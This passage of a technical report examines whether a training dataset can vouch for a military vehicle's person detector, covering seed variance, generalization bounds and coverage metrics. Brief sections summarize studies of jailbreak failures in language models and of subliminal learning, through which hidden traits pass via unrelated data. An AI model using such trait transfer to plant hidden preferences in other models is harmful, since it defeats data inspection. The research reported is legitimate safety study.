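This is the best evidence for data assurance on this question. If training runs to completion and conditions stay the same, the dataset and training procedure together determine average accuracy almost exactly. It is also a reason to be cautious about the camels, since a single class has few test pictures.

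Models with the same average accuracy can still make different mistakes. About 36 percent of Jordan's copies classified one test picture correctly, and whether a copy did so was almost unrelated to how it did on other pictures. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures. Two person-detection models with the same miss rate would probably miss different soldiers. An analyst could not work out from the dataset which soldiers the vehicle would fail to detect, though a program manager might accept that because the average risk is the same.

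Jordan's reassuring result also depended on unchanged conditions. When the ImageNet networks classified sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation rose to 0.257 points, more than seven times its value for photographs. Some types of training were unstable even without such a change. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each, and the larger had a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller.

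More recent work gives little reason to expect bigger models alone to solve the problem. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. Longer training narrowed the gap between the best and worst copies of one image classifier from 11.0 points after 10 passes through the data to 1.2 after 200. But larger models did not systematically vary less between seeds, and in image classification a high average score did not predict a small spread. These scores come from fixed test sets, so some of the spread is again due to chance.

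Object detectors that learn from only a few examples can vary much more. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds averaged 28 percent of the mean score, and on one dataset the scores ran from 6.8 to 15.0 out of 100. This result is weak evidence about a detector trained on 40,000 pictures of people, but it matters more for a unit that wants to adapt an existing detector to its own base with a few dozen photographs.

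### Large pretrained models

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model on a smaller dataset. The best evidence on how much chance matters in pretraining comes from language models, whose average performance is quite stable across repeated runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of five copies of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reported 45 new training runs at five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of different copies during training. The copies of larger models became more alike again in the later stages, while those of smaller models never did.

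Specific abilities are less predictable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all the copies were trained on the data in the same order.

Yang and Park (2026) showed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* how such a difference can stay hidden until after fine-tuning. They trained 278 copies of a small language model on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final losses all fell within a 5 percent band. They then taught each copy a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

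The median copy reached 89 percent accuracy on new questions of this kind. On questions that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent across copies. Copies that failed the mixed questions had learned the fine-tuning task as well as copies that succeeded, so the usual test did not distinguish between them.

To find the cause, Yang and Park then trained a poor copy to match the internal representation of a good one, and its accuracy on mixed questions rose from about 7 to 28 percent. Training it to imitate the good copy's outputs made no difference. The difference between the two copies was in their weights, and neither the shared dataset nor the outputs on ordinary text revealed it. The experiment took place in a tiny artificial world, so its numbers do not apply to a camera, but it is a clear example of a safety-relevant difference that could not be detected from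 the training data.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested safety behavior directly. They started with 25 pretraining datasets and three models trained on each, then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. That produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests, and compared the patterns of failure:

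| What two models have in common | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and run | 0.779 |

The second figure is much closer to the third than to the first, so the pretraining data did not determine where the models failed. All three figures are high partly because every model had the same safety training.

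The pretraining data mattered much more for how often the models failed than for where they failed. It accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in the overall failure rate, though the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 12 to 70 percent. The pretraining run accounted for another 32 percent. A careful choice of data could therefore make failures rarer while leaving a reviewer unaware of where the remaining ones occur. This matters a great deal for the supply vehicle, because a detector that fails only in fog needs different safeguards from one that fails when people kneel.

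### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An inspector can see that a dataset contains no bareheaded people. But some of what a model learns may be invisible even to someone who reads every example. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
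2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes names cats.

The trait passed between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, even though nothing in the training data mentioned an animal.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied a version of subliminal learning in image classifiers. A teacher model and a student model began with identical weights. Each had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student then learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the student classified real digits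 with an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The explanation lies in the training step. Let **g**ₘ be the direction in which the weights must change to increase the student's mismatch with the teacher, and **g**ₜ the direction that increases its errors in reading digits. Training moves the weights a small distance η against **g**ₘ, so the loss on digits changes by roughly:

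−η × (**g**ₜ · **g**ₘ)

If the two directions point even slightly the same way, the product in brackets is positive and the student gets a little better at reading digits. In the experiment, the product was positive on 78 percent of the steps, though the directions were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent, but it matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

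Researchers disagree on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and that it often faded when the instructions at test time differed from those in training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after full fine-tuning, and also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, data and architectures. Among the students that showed a clear effect, the median increase in the target preference was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they shared neither starting weights nor data order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from the OLMo model family to the Qwen family.

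None of these experiments involved a person detector trained on ordinary boxes. The closest risk for the supply vehicle is that its developer uses an existing network to label or generate training pictures, then trains a detector that starts from the same weights. An attacker might exploit the effect, but it can also happen without one. Subliminal learning still disproves the strongest version of the data argument, that a sufficiently careful inspector could tell from the examples what a model will learn. Training on the same numbers can give one model a preference and leave another unchanged, because the effect depends on the weights the model starts with.

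### What 10,000 test pictures can establish

Statistics offers a guarantee about a finished model that requires no knowledge of its training data. Let *R* be the detector's true error rate, the share of pictures it would get wrong over endless operation. Let *r* be its error rate on *n* test pictures, where each picture counts as 1 if the detector gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The guarantee concerns how far apart *r* and *R* can be.

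For any positive number *s*, the chance that *r* exceeds *R* by at least ε satisfies:

P(*r* − *R* ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−*sn*ε) × average of e^(*sn*(*r* − *R*))

This follows from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative can reach *t* times its average at most 1/*t* of the time. Because the pictures are independent, the average on the right splits into *n* factors, one per picture. A result called Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to e^(*s*²/8), since every picture counts as either 0 or 1. The whole right side is then at most e^(*ns*²/8 − *sn*ε). Choosing *s* = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2*n*ε²). Doubling it allows for errors in either direction, and the result is Hoeffding's bound:

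P(|*r* − *R*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2*n*) = √(3.689 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

With 10,000 test pictures, the measured error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The formula does not depend on the number of weights or the quality of the training data. Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of 3,000 pictures without a miss.

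The guarantee holds only if the test pictures are independent and come from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Ten thousand frames from 20 evenings of video amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent pictures. The guarantee also fails if the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of people by day and 10 percent at dusk, and 5 percent of the test pictures show dusk. Its overall miss rate is 1.45 percent. If the base moves its deliveries so that dusk makes up 30 percent of encounters, the rate rises to 3.7 percent, well outside the 1.4-point margin.

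### Why training pictures give a weaker guarantee

Hoeffding's bound applies to a model the developer fixed before seeing the test pictures. A developer cannot apply it to the training pictures, because training adjusted the weights to fit them. A program that only stored those pictures would have a training error of zero.

The simplest remedy is to demand a guarantee that holds for every model that training could have produced. The chance that at least one of *K* models breaks the margin is no more than the sum of their individual chances, a rule called the union bound. That multiplies the right side of Hoeffding's bound by *K*. Setting it to 0.05 again and solving for *n* gives:

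*n* = (ln *K* + ln 40) ÷ 2ε²

A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has 32 million bits, so *K* is at most 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and ln *K* is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. For a gap of 1 percentage point, ε is 0.01:

*n* = 22,200,000 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 111 billion

The developer would need about 111 billion independent training pictures. With only 40,000, the same formula gives a margin of about 1,665 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

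This shows only that a simple union bound argument cannot turn a low training error into a guarantee, not that 40,000 pictures are too few. The bound covers every possible setting of the weights, including absurd ones that training would never reach, and real networks do well with far less data.

A developer needs comparatively little held-out data, even when training several detectors and using the test set to choose one. With 100 finished candidates and 10,000 test pictures, *K* is 100 and the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

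Modern bounds on training data are much tighter because they favor simple models. If the developer could commit in advance to models that can be described in 10,000 bits, *K* would fall to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The number of pictures needed for a 1-point gap would drop to about 35 million, and 40,000 pictures would give a margin of 29 points. The PAC-Bayes method refines this idea by assigning a weight to every possible model before training, with more weight on simpler ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that, for a pretrained model, only the change made after pretraining needs a short description.

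Methods for bounding generalization error now give meaningful results for real networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* (2025) reviews earlier work on image classifiers, including a study that bounded a network's error rate on ImageNet at 40.9 percent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends meaningful bounds to language models with 70 billion parameters. The ImageNet bound is an achievement for the theory, but it is too high for a safety board to use.

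Even a much tighter bound would not let an assessor judge a dataset before a model has been trained on it, because calculating the bound requires the trained model's error on the training data and a measure of the model's complexity. The bound would also cover only average error, and only while conditions stay the same as those the training data came from.

### Fixed seeds, recorded settings and repeated training

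Supporters of data assurance can reasonably reply that a dataset, together with the starting weights, settings, software and seed, might determine a model even if the dataset alone may not. Kuwajima and colleagues asked developers to record these things.

Training twice with the same data and seed can still produce different models. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a processor adds them can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because the computer rounds away the 1 when adding it to −100,000,000. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and training can magnify the tiny differences that result. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that such effects in low-level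 software can matter as much as a completely new set of starting weights. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

Chang and colleagues retrained one of their language models twice with its original seed, on different hardware and software. The three models' patterns of failures had a correlation of only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. Many developers may not expect this. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners and found that 84 percent were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any variation.

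For stricter control, Pham and colleagues recommend loading the data in a fixed order, allowing only deterministic versions of each operation and, if necessary, running sensitive operations on a single processor thread. In the 1,000-run experiment, deterministic training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18, and training a large model entirely on one thread could take months or years. For a safety-critical detector of modest size, stricter control is probably worth the extra time. An auditor could then repeat the training and confirm that the weights on the vehicle came from the approved dataset, and an engineer could investigate a failure without the model changing between runs.

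But reproducible training does not show that the model is safe. If the detector with *b* = 0.8 misses the bareheaded mechanic, an exact copy misses him too. Fixing the seed selects one of the many models that fit the data, but does not ensure that it is a good one.

Training the detector many times with different seeds is more informative. Suppose the developer trains 20 detectors on the same data and gives each the same hard test, such as finding 99 percent of kneeling people at dusk. If all 20 pass, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of such training runs would fail. Getting that figure below 1 percent with the same confidence would take 299 runs, all of them successful. Repeated training is the closest a developer can come to testing whether the data determines the behavior that matters. Conditions in which the detectors disagree are also good places to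 look for gaps in the data. However, repeated training cannot expose a shortcut that all the detectors share.

Repeated runs also matter for comparing datasets. When Chang and colleagues judged two pretraining datasets using one model trained on each, they ranked the failure rates in the wrong order 23 percent of the time. The Army's method of damaging a dataset and retraining could likewise mislead a developer if it used only one run at each quality level.

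All the supply vehicles would carry the same weights, so variation between training runs would not affect them until the first update. If the developer adds 500 pictures of bareheaded mechanics and trains again, even with the old seed, the result is a different detector. The old test results do not apply to it, and it may miss people the previous version found.

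## Whether dataset coverage can be measured and predicts failures

Two detectors trained on the same pictures can miss different people, so an engineer can't work out from the dataset exactly what a detector will do. Supporters of data assurance can make the weaker claim that detectors fail most often in conditions missing from their training data. If that is true, and engineers can measure those gaps, they know where to expect failures, much as a structural coverage report lists the parts of a program that no test has reached.

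### Turning an operating domain into a number

An operational design domain often starts out as a phrase such as "unpaved tracks, day and night, in all weather." To measure coverage, an engineer turns it into attributes, each with a short list of values. For the supply vehicle's person detector, the list might be:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Full daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
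| Posture | Standing, kneeling, sitting, lying |
| Distance | Under 10 m, 10–20 m, 20–30 m, 30–40 m |
| Clothing | Uniform with helmet, uniform without helmet, work clothes, reflective vest |
| Background | Open track, bushes, buildings, vehicles |

Each picture of a person gets one value per attribute. Checking that all 24 values occur somewhere is easy but establishes little, because a detector may handle dusk and kneeling people separately and still miss a kneeling person at dusk. Engineers therefore borrow combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software testing that counts combinations of values. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset as:

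coverage = combinations of *t* values in the dataset ÷ possible combinations of *t* values

Six attributes form 15 pairs and 20 triples, so the possible combinations are:

- pairs of values: 15 × 4² = 240
- triples of values: 20 × 4³ = 1,280
- full combinations of all six: 4⁶ = 4,096

Twenty attributes with four values each produce 3,040 pairs of values but about a trillion full combinations. Software testers usually test only small combinations because, in ordinary programs, interactions among a few factors cause nearly all failures. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the whole method assumes this pattern, which nobody has established for neural networks in general.

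Suppose the developer's dataset contains 216 of the 240 pairs, or 90 percent. All the night pictures come from one session, with a single helmeted soldier standing on an open track in clear weather, 10 to 20 meters away. Night is therefore never paired with three of the four values of each of the other five attributes, which leaves 15 pairs missing. The snow pictures all show helmeted soldiers standing in front of buildings, which accounts for the other nine. Because of these 24 missing pairs, the dataset cannot contain 1,779 of the 4,096 full combinations, including 1,023 of the 1,024 at night. The dataset has 90 percent pair coverage but almost no information about people at night, so the list of missing pairs is far more useful than the percentage.

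The percentage also depends on how the engineer divides the attributes. If the engineer adds no pictures but merges dusk and night into a single value, "dark," the dusk pictures fill all 15 night gaps, and coverage rises to 211 of 220 pairs, or 96 percent.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make such choices less arbitrary. Engineers merge closely related attributes, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, and remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. They then divide each attribute into ranges, with narrower ranges where safety depends more on the exact value. A combination of ranges counts as covered if it contains at least one data point, and the target is 100 percent coverage.

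Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Physics shortens the list of combinations here. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the largest height difference that can still lead to a near collision τ seconds later is:

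*h* = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, *h* is 633 feet, so engineers need no data on aircraft farther apart than that.

| Set of combinations | Possible | Covered by existing data |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | Not calculated |
| After simplifying two variables | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.4%) |
| After removing harmless and unreachable cases | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.6%) |

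The existing data had 1.97 million rows, an average of about 300 for each combination it covered. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low percentages are not surprising, but they show that a large dataset can have little variety. The engineers then removed more than two-thirds of the covered combinations as harmless or unreachable.

Stefani and colleagues made the largest reduction, eliminating 99.7 percent of the combinations, through simplifying assumptions rather than physics. They treated the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed and ignored the system's previous advice. That advice is one of the system's state variables, so the system could in principle respond well after one instruction and badly after another. Physics helps even less with camera images, because it doesn't limit attributes such as a soldier's clothing. The method also excludes attributes that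 engineers can't put on an ordered scale, which probably rules out clothing and background.

### What practitioners lack

Engineers in industry report the same difficulty. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people connected with five companies, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Six described a lack of requirements for how varied the data should be and of criteria for deciding when a dataset is complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another wondered what it means to collect data "under varying weather conditions."

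Some companies also define the design domain by the data they have. This is circular, because a developer who lacks snow images can raise the coverage figure by removing snow from the domain. That exclusion is legitimate only if the vehicle is actually kept off the road when it snows.

Ten interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and two of the interviewees were academic researchers. The interviews also predate the publication of ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' guidance on artificial intelligence. But the basic gap remained in 2026. EASA's guidance calls for test data that covers the whole operating domain with "the necessary level of completeness," but Stefani and colleagues found no standard engineering method for demonstrating that completeness.

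### Comparing training data with conditions of use

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), avoided the need to list every possible condition by comparing two datasets with each other. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is:

difference = combinations in the operating data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the operating data

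A value of 0 means that the training data contains every combination found in operation, and 1 means that it contains none of them, so high values are bad despite the word "coverage."

Suppose the supply vehicle moves to a new base. Pictures from its first month there contain 180 pairs of values, and 18 of these are missing from the 216 pairs in the training data, so the difference is 18 ÷ 180, or 0.10. In the other direction, 54 of the 216 training pairs never occur at the new base, so the difference is 54 ÷ 216, or 0.25. Only the 0.10 is a safety concern, because the 0.25 reflects training data that is not needed at this base.

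In the best-known test of the measure, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*) trained a network to recognize aircraft in about 22,000 satellite pictures from southern California and then tested it on about 10,000 from the north of the state. They described each picture by 12 measurements of color and brightness. They divided each measurement into three ranges and paired each range with the label "plane" or "no plane," which gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

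Eight of the 67 pairs in the northern data were missing from the southern data, a difference of 0.12, but only one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the northern data, a difference of 0.02. The eight pairs missing from the south all involved planes, mostly in pictures that were dark or had large variations in brightness. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports the same asymmetry in accuracy, which dropped when a model moved from south to north but not when one moved from north to south.

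Cody and colleagues then added northern pictures that contained missing combinations, this time of five values, and compared the result with adding the same number of random northern pictures:

| Training data | Accuracy on northern pictures |
|---|---|
| Southern pictures only | 93% |
| Plus 146 random northern pictures | 95% |
| Plus 146 pictures with missing combinations that include the label | 96% |
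| Plus 157 random northern pictures | 95% |
| Plus 157 pictures with any missing combination | 97% |

The evidence that filling gaps works better than adding random data is weaker than it looks, because the team removed the added pictures from the test set, and the chosen pictures were probably harder than average. The original model made about 700 errors on 10,000 pictures. If all 157 chosen pictures were among those errors, removing them would have raised its accuracy to 94.5 percent without any new training, which could account for most of the two-point advantage over random pictures. A fairer test would have set aside a fixed group of northern pictures before choosing any for training.

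### Whether gaps match failures

Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each picture by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and its position on a map that another network had made of the pictures. They counted a rotated picture as uncovered if it had any pair of factor values that no upright picture had.

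| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Rotated pairs missing from upright data | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Accuracy on covered pictures | Accuracy on uncovered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

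At every angle, the network did worse on uncovered pictures, which supports using coverage to find difficult test cases. The table gives little support for using coverage to predict how well a model will do in a new place. The safety-relevant difference, the share of new pairs missing from the training data, is 7 percent at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, but accuracy at those angles is 95, 27 and 20 percent. Accuracy instead tracks the reverse difference, the share of training pairs missing from the new data.

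The network can also fail on covered pictures. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 pictures were covered, but the network got only about a fifth of them right. Rotation caused the failures but was not on the list of factors. One listed factor, map position, captured part of rotation's effect. When the team left out map position, the correlation between coverage and errors disappeared.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) described a better experiment, which changes only the coverage gap, in a talk with the same title as the digits paper. They used RarePlanes, a set of satellite pictures of aircraft. For each combination they studied, they trained a model from scratch on the same number of pictures, none containing that combination, and tested it on pictures with and without the combination. The table gives *p*-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had no effect.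 Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the model finds.

| Attribute | *p*-value for precision | *p*-value for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome, such as desert or forest | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

The results for biome and hour are convincing even after a strict correction for making ten comparisons, but those for resolution and season are not. Gaps in some attributes therefore affect performance. The result for viewing angle is surprising because most engineers would have expected it to be among the most important attributes. Lanus and Freeman warn that including unimportant attributes or leaving out important ones can make coverage figures misleading. Developers can find out which attributes matter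 only by training models, so they can't decide which ones to count from the dataset alone.

Checking whether a combination occurs also ignores how often it occurs. Because each picture contains 15 pairs, 25 well-chosen pictures can contain all 240 pairs for the person detector, but nobody would expect a detector to learn from 25 pictures. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single test with the right combination can reveal a fault in ordinary software, whereas a model learns through repetition. They measured how unevenly combinations occurred in a dataset and trained several simpler kinds of model on it. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Their pilot study used only one dataset, but its results don't support a simple rule such as "at least 500 pictures of every pair."

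### Newer results

In earlier studies, coverage measures predicted errors much better on some datasets than on others. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that they predict errors better after metric learning, which represents the data so that similar examples lie close together. Results from 2026 are less favorable.

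The clearest negative result concerns test coverage. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They altered 1,500 pictures and questions in ways such as blurring the picture or adding typing errors, and tested 400 combinations of changes on each question. For two models from the Qwen family, they took the questions that survived every single change and looked for those that failed under some combination. They then compared ways to find these vulnerable questions with only 25 tests each:

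| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair of values | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| By the failures of other models | About 80% |

Covering every pair of values worked better than choosing at random but worse than trying the strongest changes. The failures often depended on combinations of four values, so a suite that covered every pair missed more than 40 percent of the vulnerable questions. For the supply vehicle, a record of the people earlier detectors missed may guide testing better than a complete table of pairs.

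Pedestrian detection is closer to the supply vehicle's task. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged risky conditions such as darkness, crowds and small or partly hidden pedestrians in 1,000 frames from a driving dataset. Of 200 frames chosen for their risk, 98.5 percent contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34 percent of 200 random frames.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames had a risk tag, and an untagged frame could not count as a success, so random selection could reach only about 37 percent. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the risky frames (87.3 percent) than in the random ones (95.5 percent), probably because several tags relied on a detector first detecting people, so anyone it missed could not be tagged as small or hidden. Hüger presents the figures as a measure of how productive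 an audit is, not of how robust the detector is, and recommends reporting the conditions with too little evidence, such as night, which had two frames in the whole pool.

Other studies have trouble separating the effect of coverage from the effects of factors that vary with it. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) tried to predict when models that control robots would fail. As the researchers added recorded movements, coverage increased and the predictions improved, but after controlling for the amount of data, they found no evidence that coverage itself explained the improvement. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) compared errors on camera views inside and outside the range used in training. Every view outside that range also had an unfamiliar camera height, so the experiment could not distinguish the effect of the coverage gap from the effect of height.

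### The Air Force's target-recognition test

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, gave a well-known military example of a data gap. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports his account of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was only about 25 percent.

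The 90 percent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers during the failed test, not its earlier accuracy. Simpson described the program as "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The report states that the program performed well in the original conditions but gives no accuracy figure for them.

The case is good evidence that a model's confidence may give no warning when conditions change. This matters for any design that hands control to a backup only when the learned component reports low confidence. The case is weaker evidence for coverage measurement. A table with rows for viewing angle and number of missiles would have exposed the gap before the test, but it would not have predicted a fall to 25 percent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so readers can't tell from the report which change caused the drop. Viewing angle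 made no detectable difference in the RarePlanes experiment, so an engineer can't simply copy the list of important attributes from one project to another.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Combination coverage can't reveal a gap in an unlisted attribute. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training data lacked huskies in snow. An engineer who had listed breed, posture and distance but not background could have reported 100 percent coverage. The supply vehicle's table has the same weakness, because it has no row for mud on the lens.

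Adding attributes helps, but it makes the table grow quickly. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates how often a vision component fails in each situation, but with dozens of attributes, most situations have so little data that the estimates depend mainly on the engineers' initial assumptions. The method also can't account for conditions that nobody has encountered or imagined.

An alternative to using a list is to measure how similar the pictures are. DataEval's *Coverage* describes a tool that flags any picture with too few similar ones in the dataset. If a dataset has plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, an ordinary check of the recorded attributes may miss the problem, whereas the similarity check can flag the beach pictures for an engineer to examine. It could also flag pictures of a soldier under a tarpaulin if there were only three. If there were none, the tool would have nothing to flag,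 so finding absent conditions still requires a hazard analysis, field trials or accident reports.

### Filling gaps with synthetic pictures

Engineers who find a gap in a dataset still have to fill it. Carmakers can send out more cars with cameras, but armed forces can't easily photograph an opponent's missiles from every angle, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images. In one night, a simulator could produce thousands of images of soldiers kneeling at dusk for the supply vehicle's dataset.

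Those pictures would close the gap in the coverage table even if the detector learned nothing useful from them. If every kneeling soldier at dusk is synthetic, the detector may learn to recognize the simulator's smooth shading instead of the person. The developer could add the picture's source, real or synthetic, as a seventh attribute. Even then, pair coverage could be complete if the dataset contained real kneeling soldiers by day, real standing soldiers at dusk, and synthetic kneeling soldiers at dusk. The developer would have to count triples to find that no real picture shows a soldier kneeling at dusk.

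In the digits experiment, Cody, Lanus and colleagues retrained their network using only rotated pictures with missing combinations, and its accuracy did not improve. Mixing such pictures into a random sample made training less efficient. Choosing pictures from the wider regions around the gaps worked better, perhaps because the network then received ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. A developer adding pictures of soldiers kneeling at dusk should therefore add related scenes too, such as soldiers kneeling in the late afternoon.

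Synthetic data can still be worthwhile. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* describes seven versions of an aircraft detector, the best of which was trained on a mixture of real, augmented and synthetic pictures. The tests used 30 real locations that also appeared in the training data and 45 that did not. Testing on real pictures from new places is the right way to check whether synthetic training data has filled a gap. For conditions too dangerous to photograph with people, the supply vehicle's developer could use realistic dummies on a real track.

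### When an enemy changes the conditions

In war, an opponent can choose the conditions a system operates in, but coverage measures usually treat those conditions as independent of the opponent. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapons maker who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged." An opponent who learns this has an obvious reason to camouflage its forces.

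A detector's overall miss rate depends on the mix of conditions, and an attack can change that mix within minutes. If the person detector misses half of the people lying in smoke, those misses barely affect the overall rate while smoke is rare. They become deadly during an attack, when the base's soldiers drop to the ground and smoke drifts across the track.

An attack can change light, posture, weather-like obscurants and background at once, the kind of combination that pair coverage does not measure. Set-difference coverage can detect such a change only after someone has collected pictures of it. Lanus, Lee and Freeman propose using combinatorial methods to search for inputs that a model handles badly, which would help both defenders and attackers. A program should therefore protect its list of missing combinations as carefully as it protects information about other known weaknesses.

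### How this compares with code coverage

Dataset coverage doesn't prove that a detector works, but structural coverage doesn't prove that code works either, so this limitation alone isn't a fair reason to reject dataset coverage. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) ask what perfect coverage of a program's code reveals about its response to rare inputs. It often reveals very little, because a program can pass every MC/DC test and still lack a rule it needs. Dataset coverage has one advantage here, because a table of operating conditions can include fog even if nothing in the code refers to it.

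Stefani and colleagues similarly compare dataset coverage to software testing. A test reveals a software fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting a picture in every cell of a coverage table corresponds only to running the code. They therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and as a complement to checking the model's behavior.

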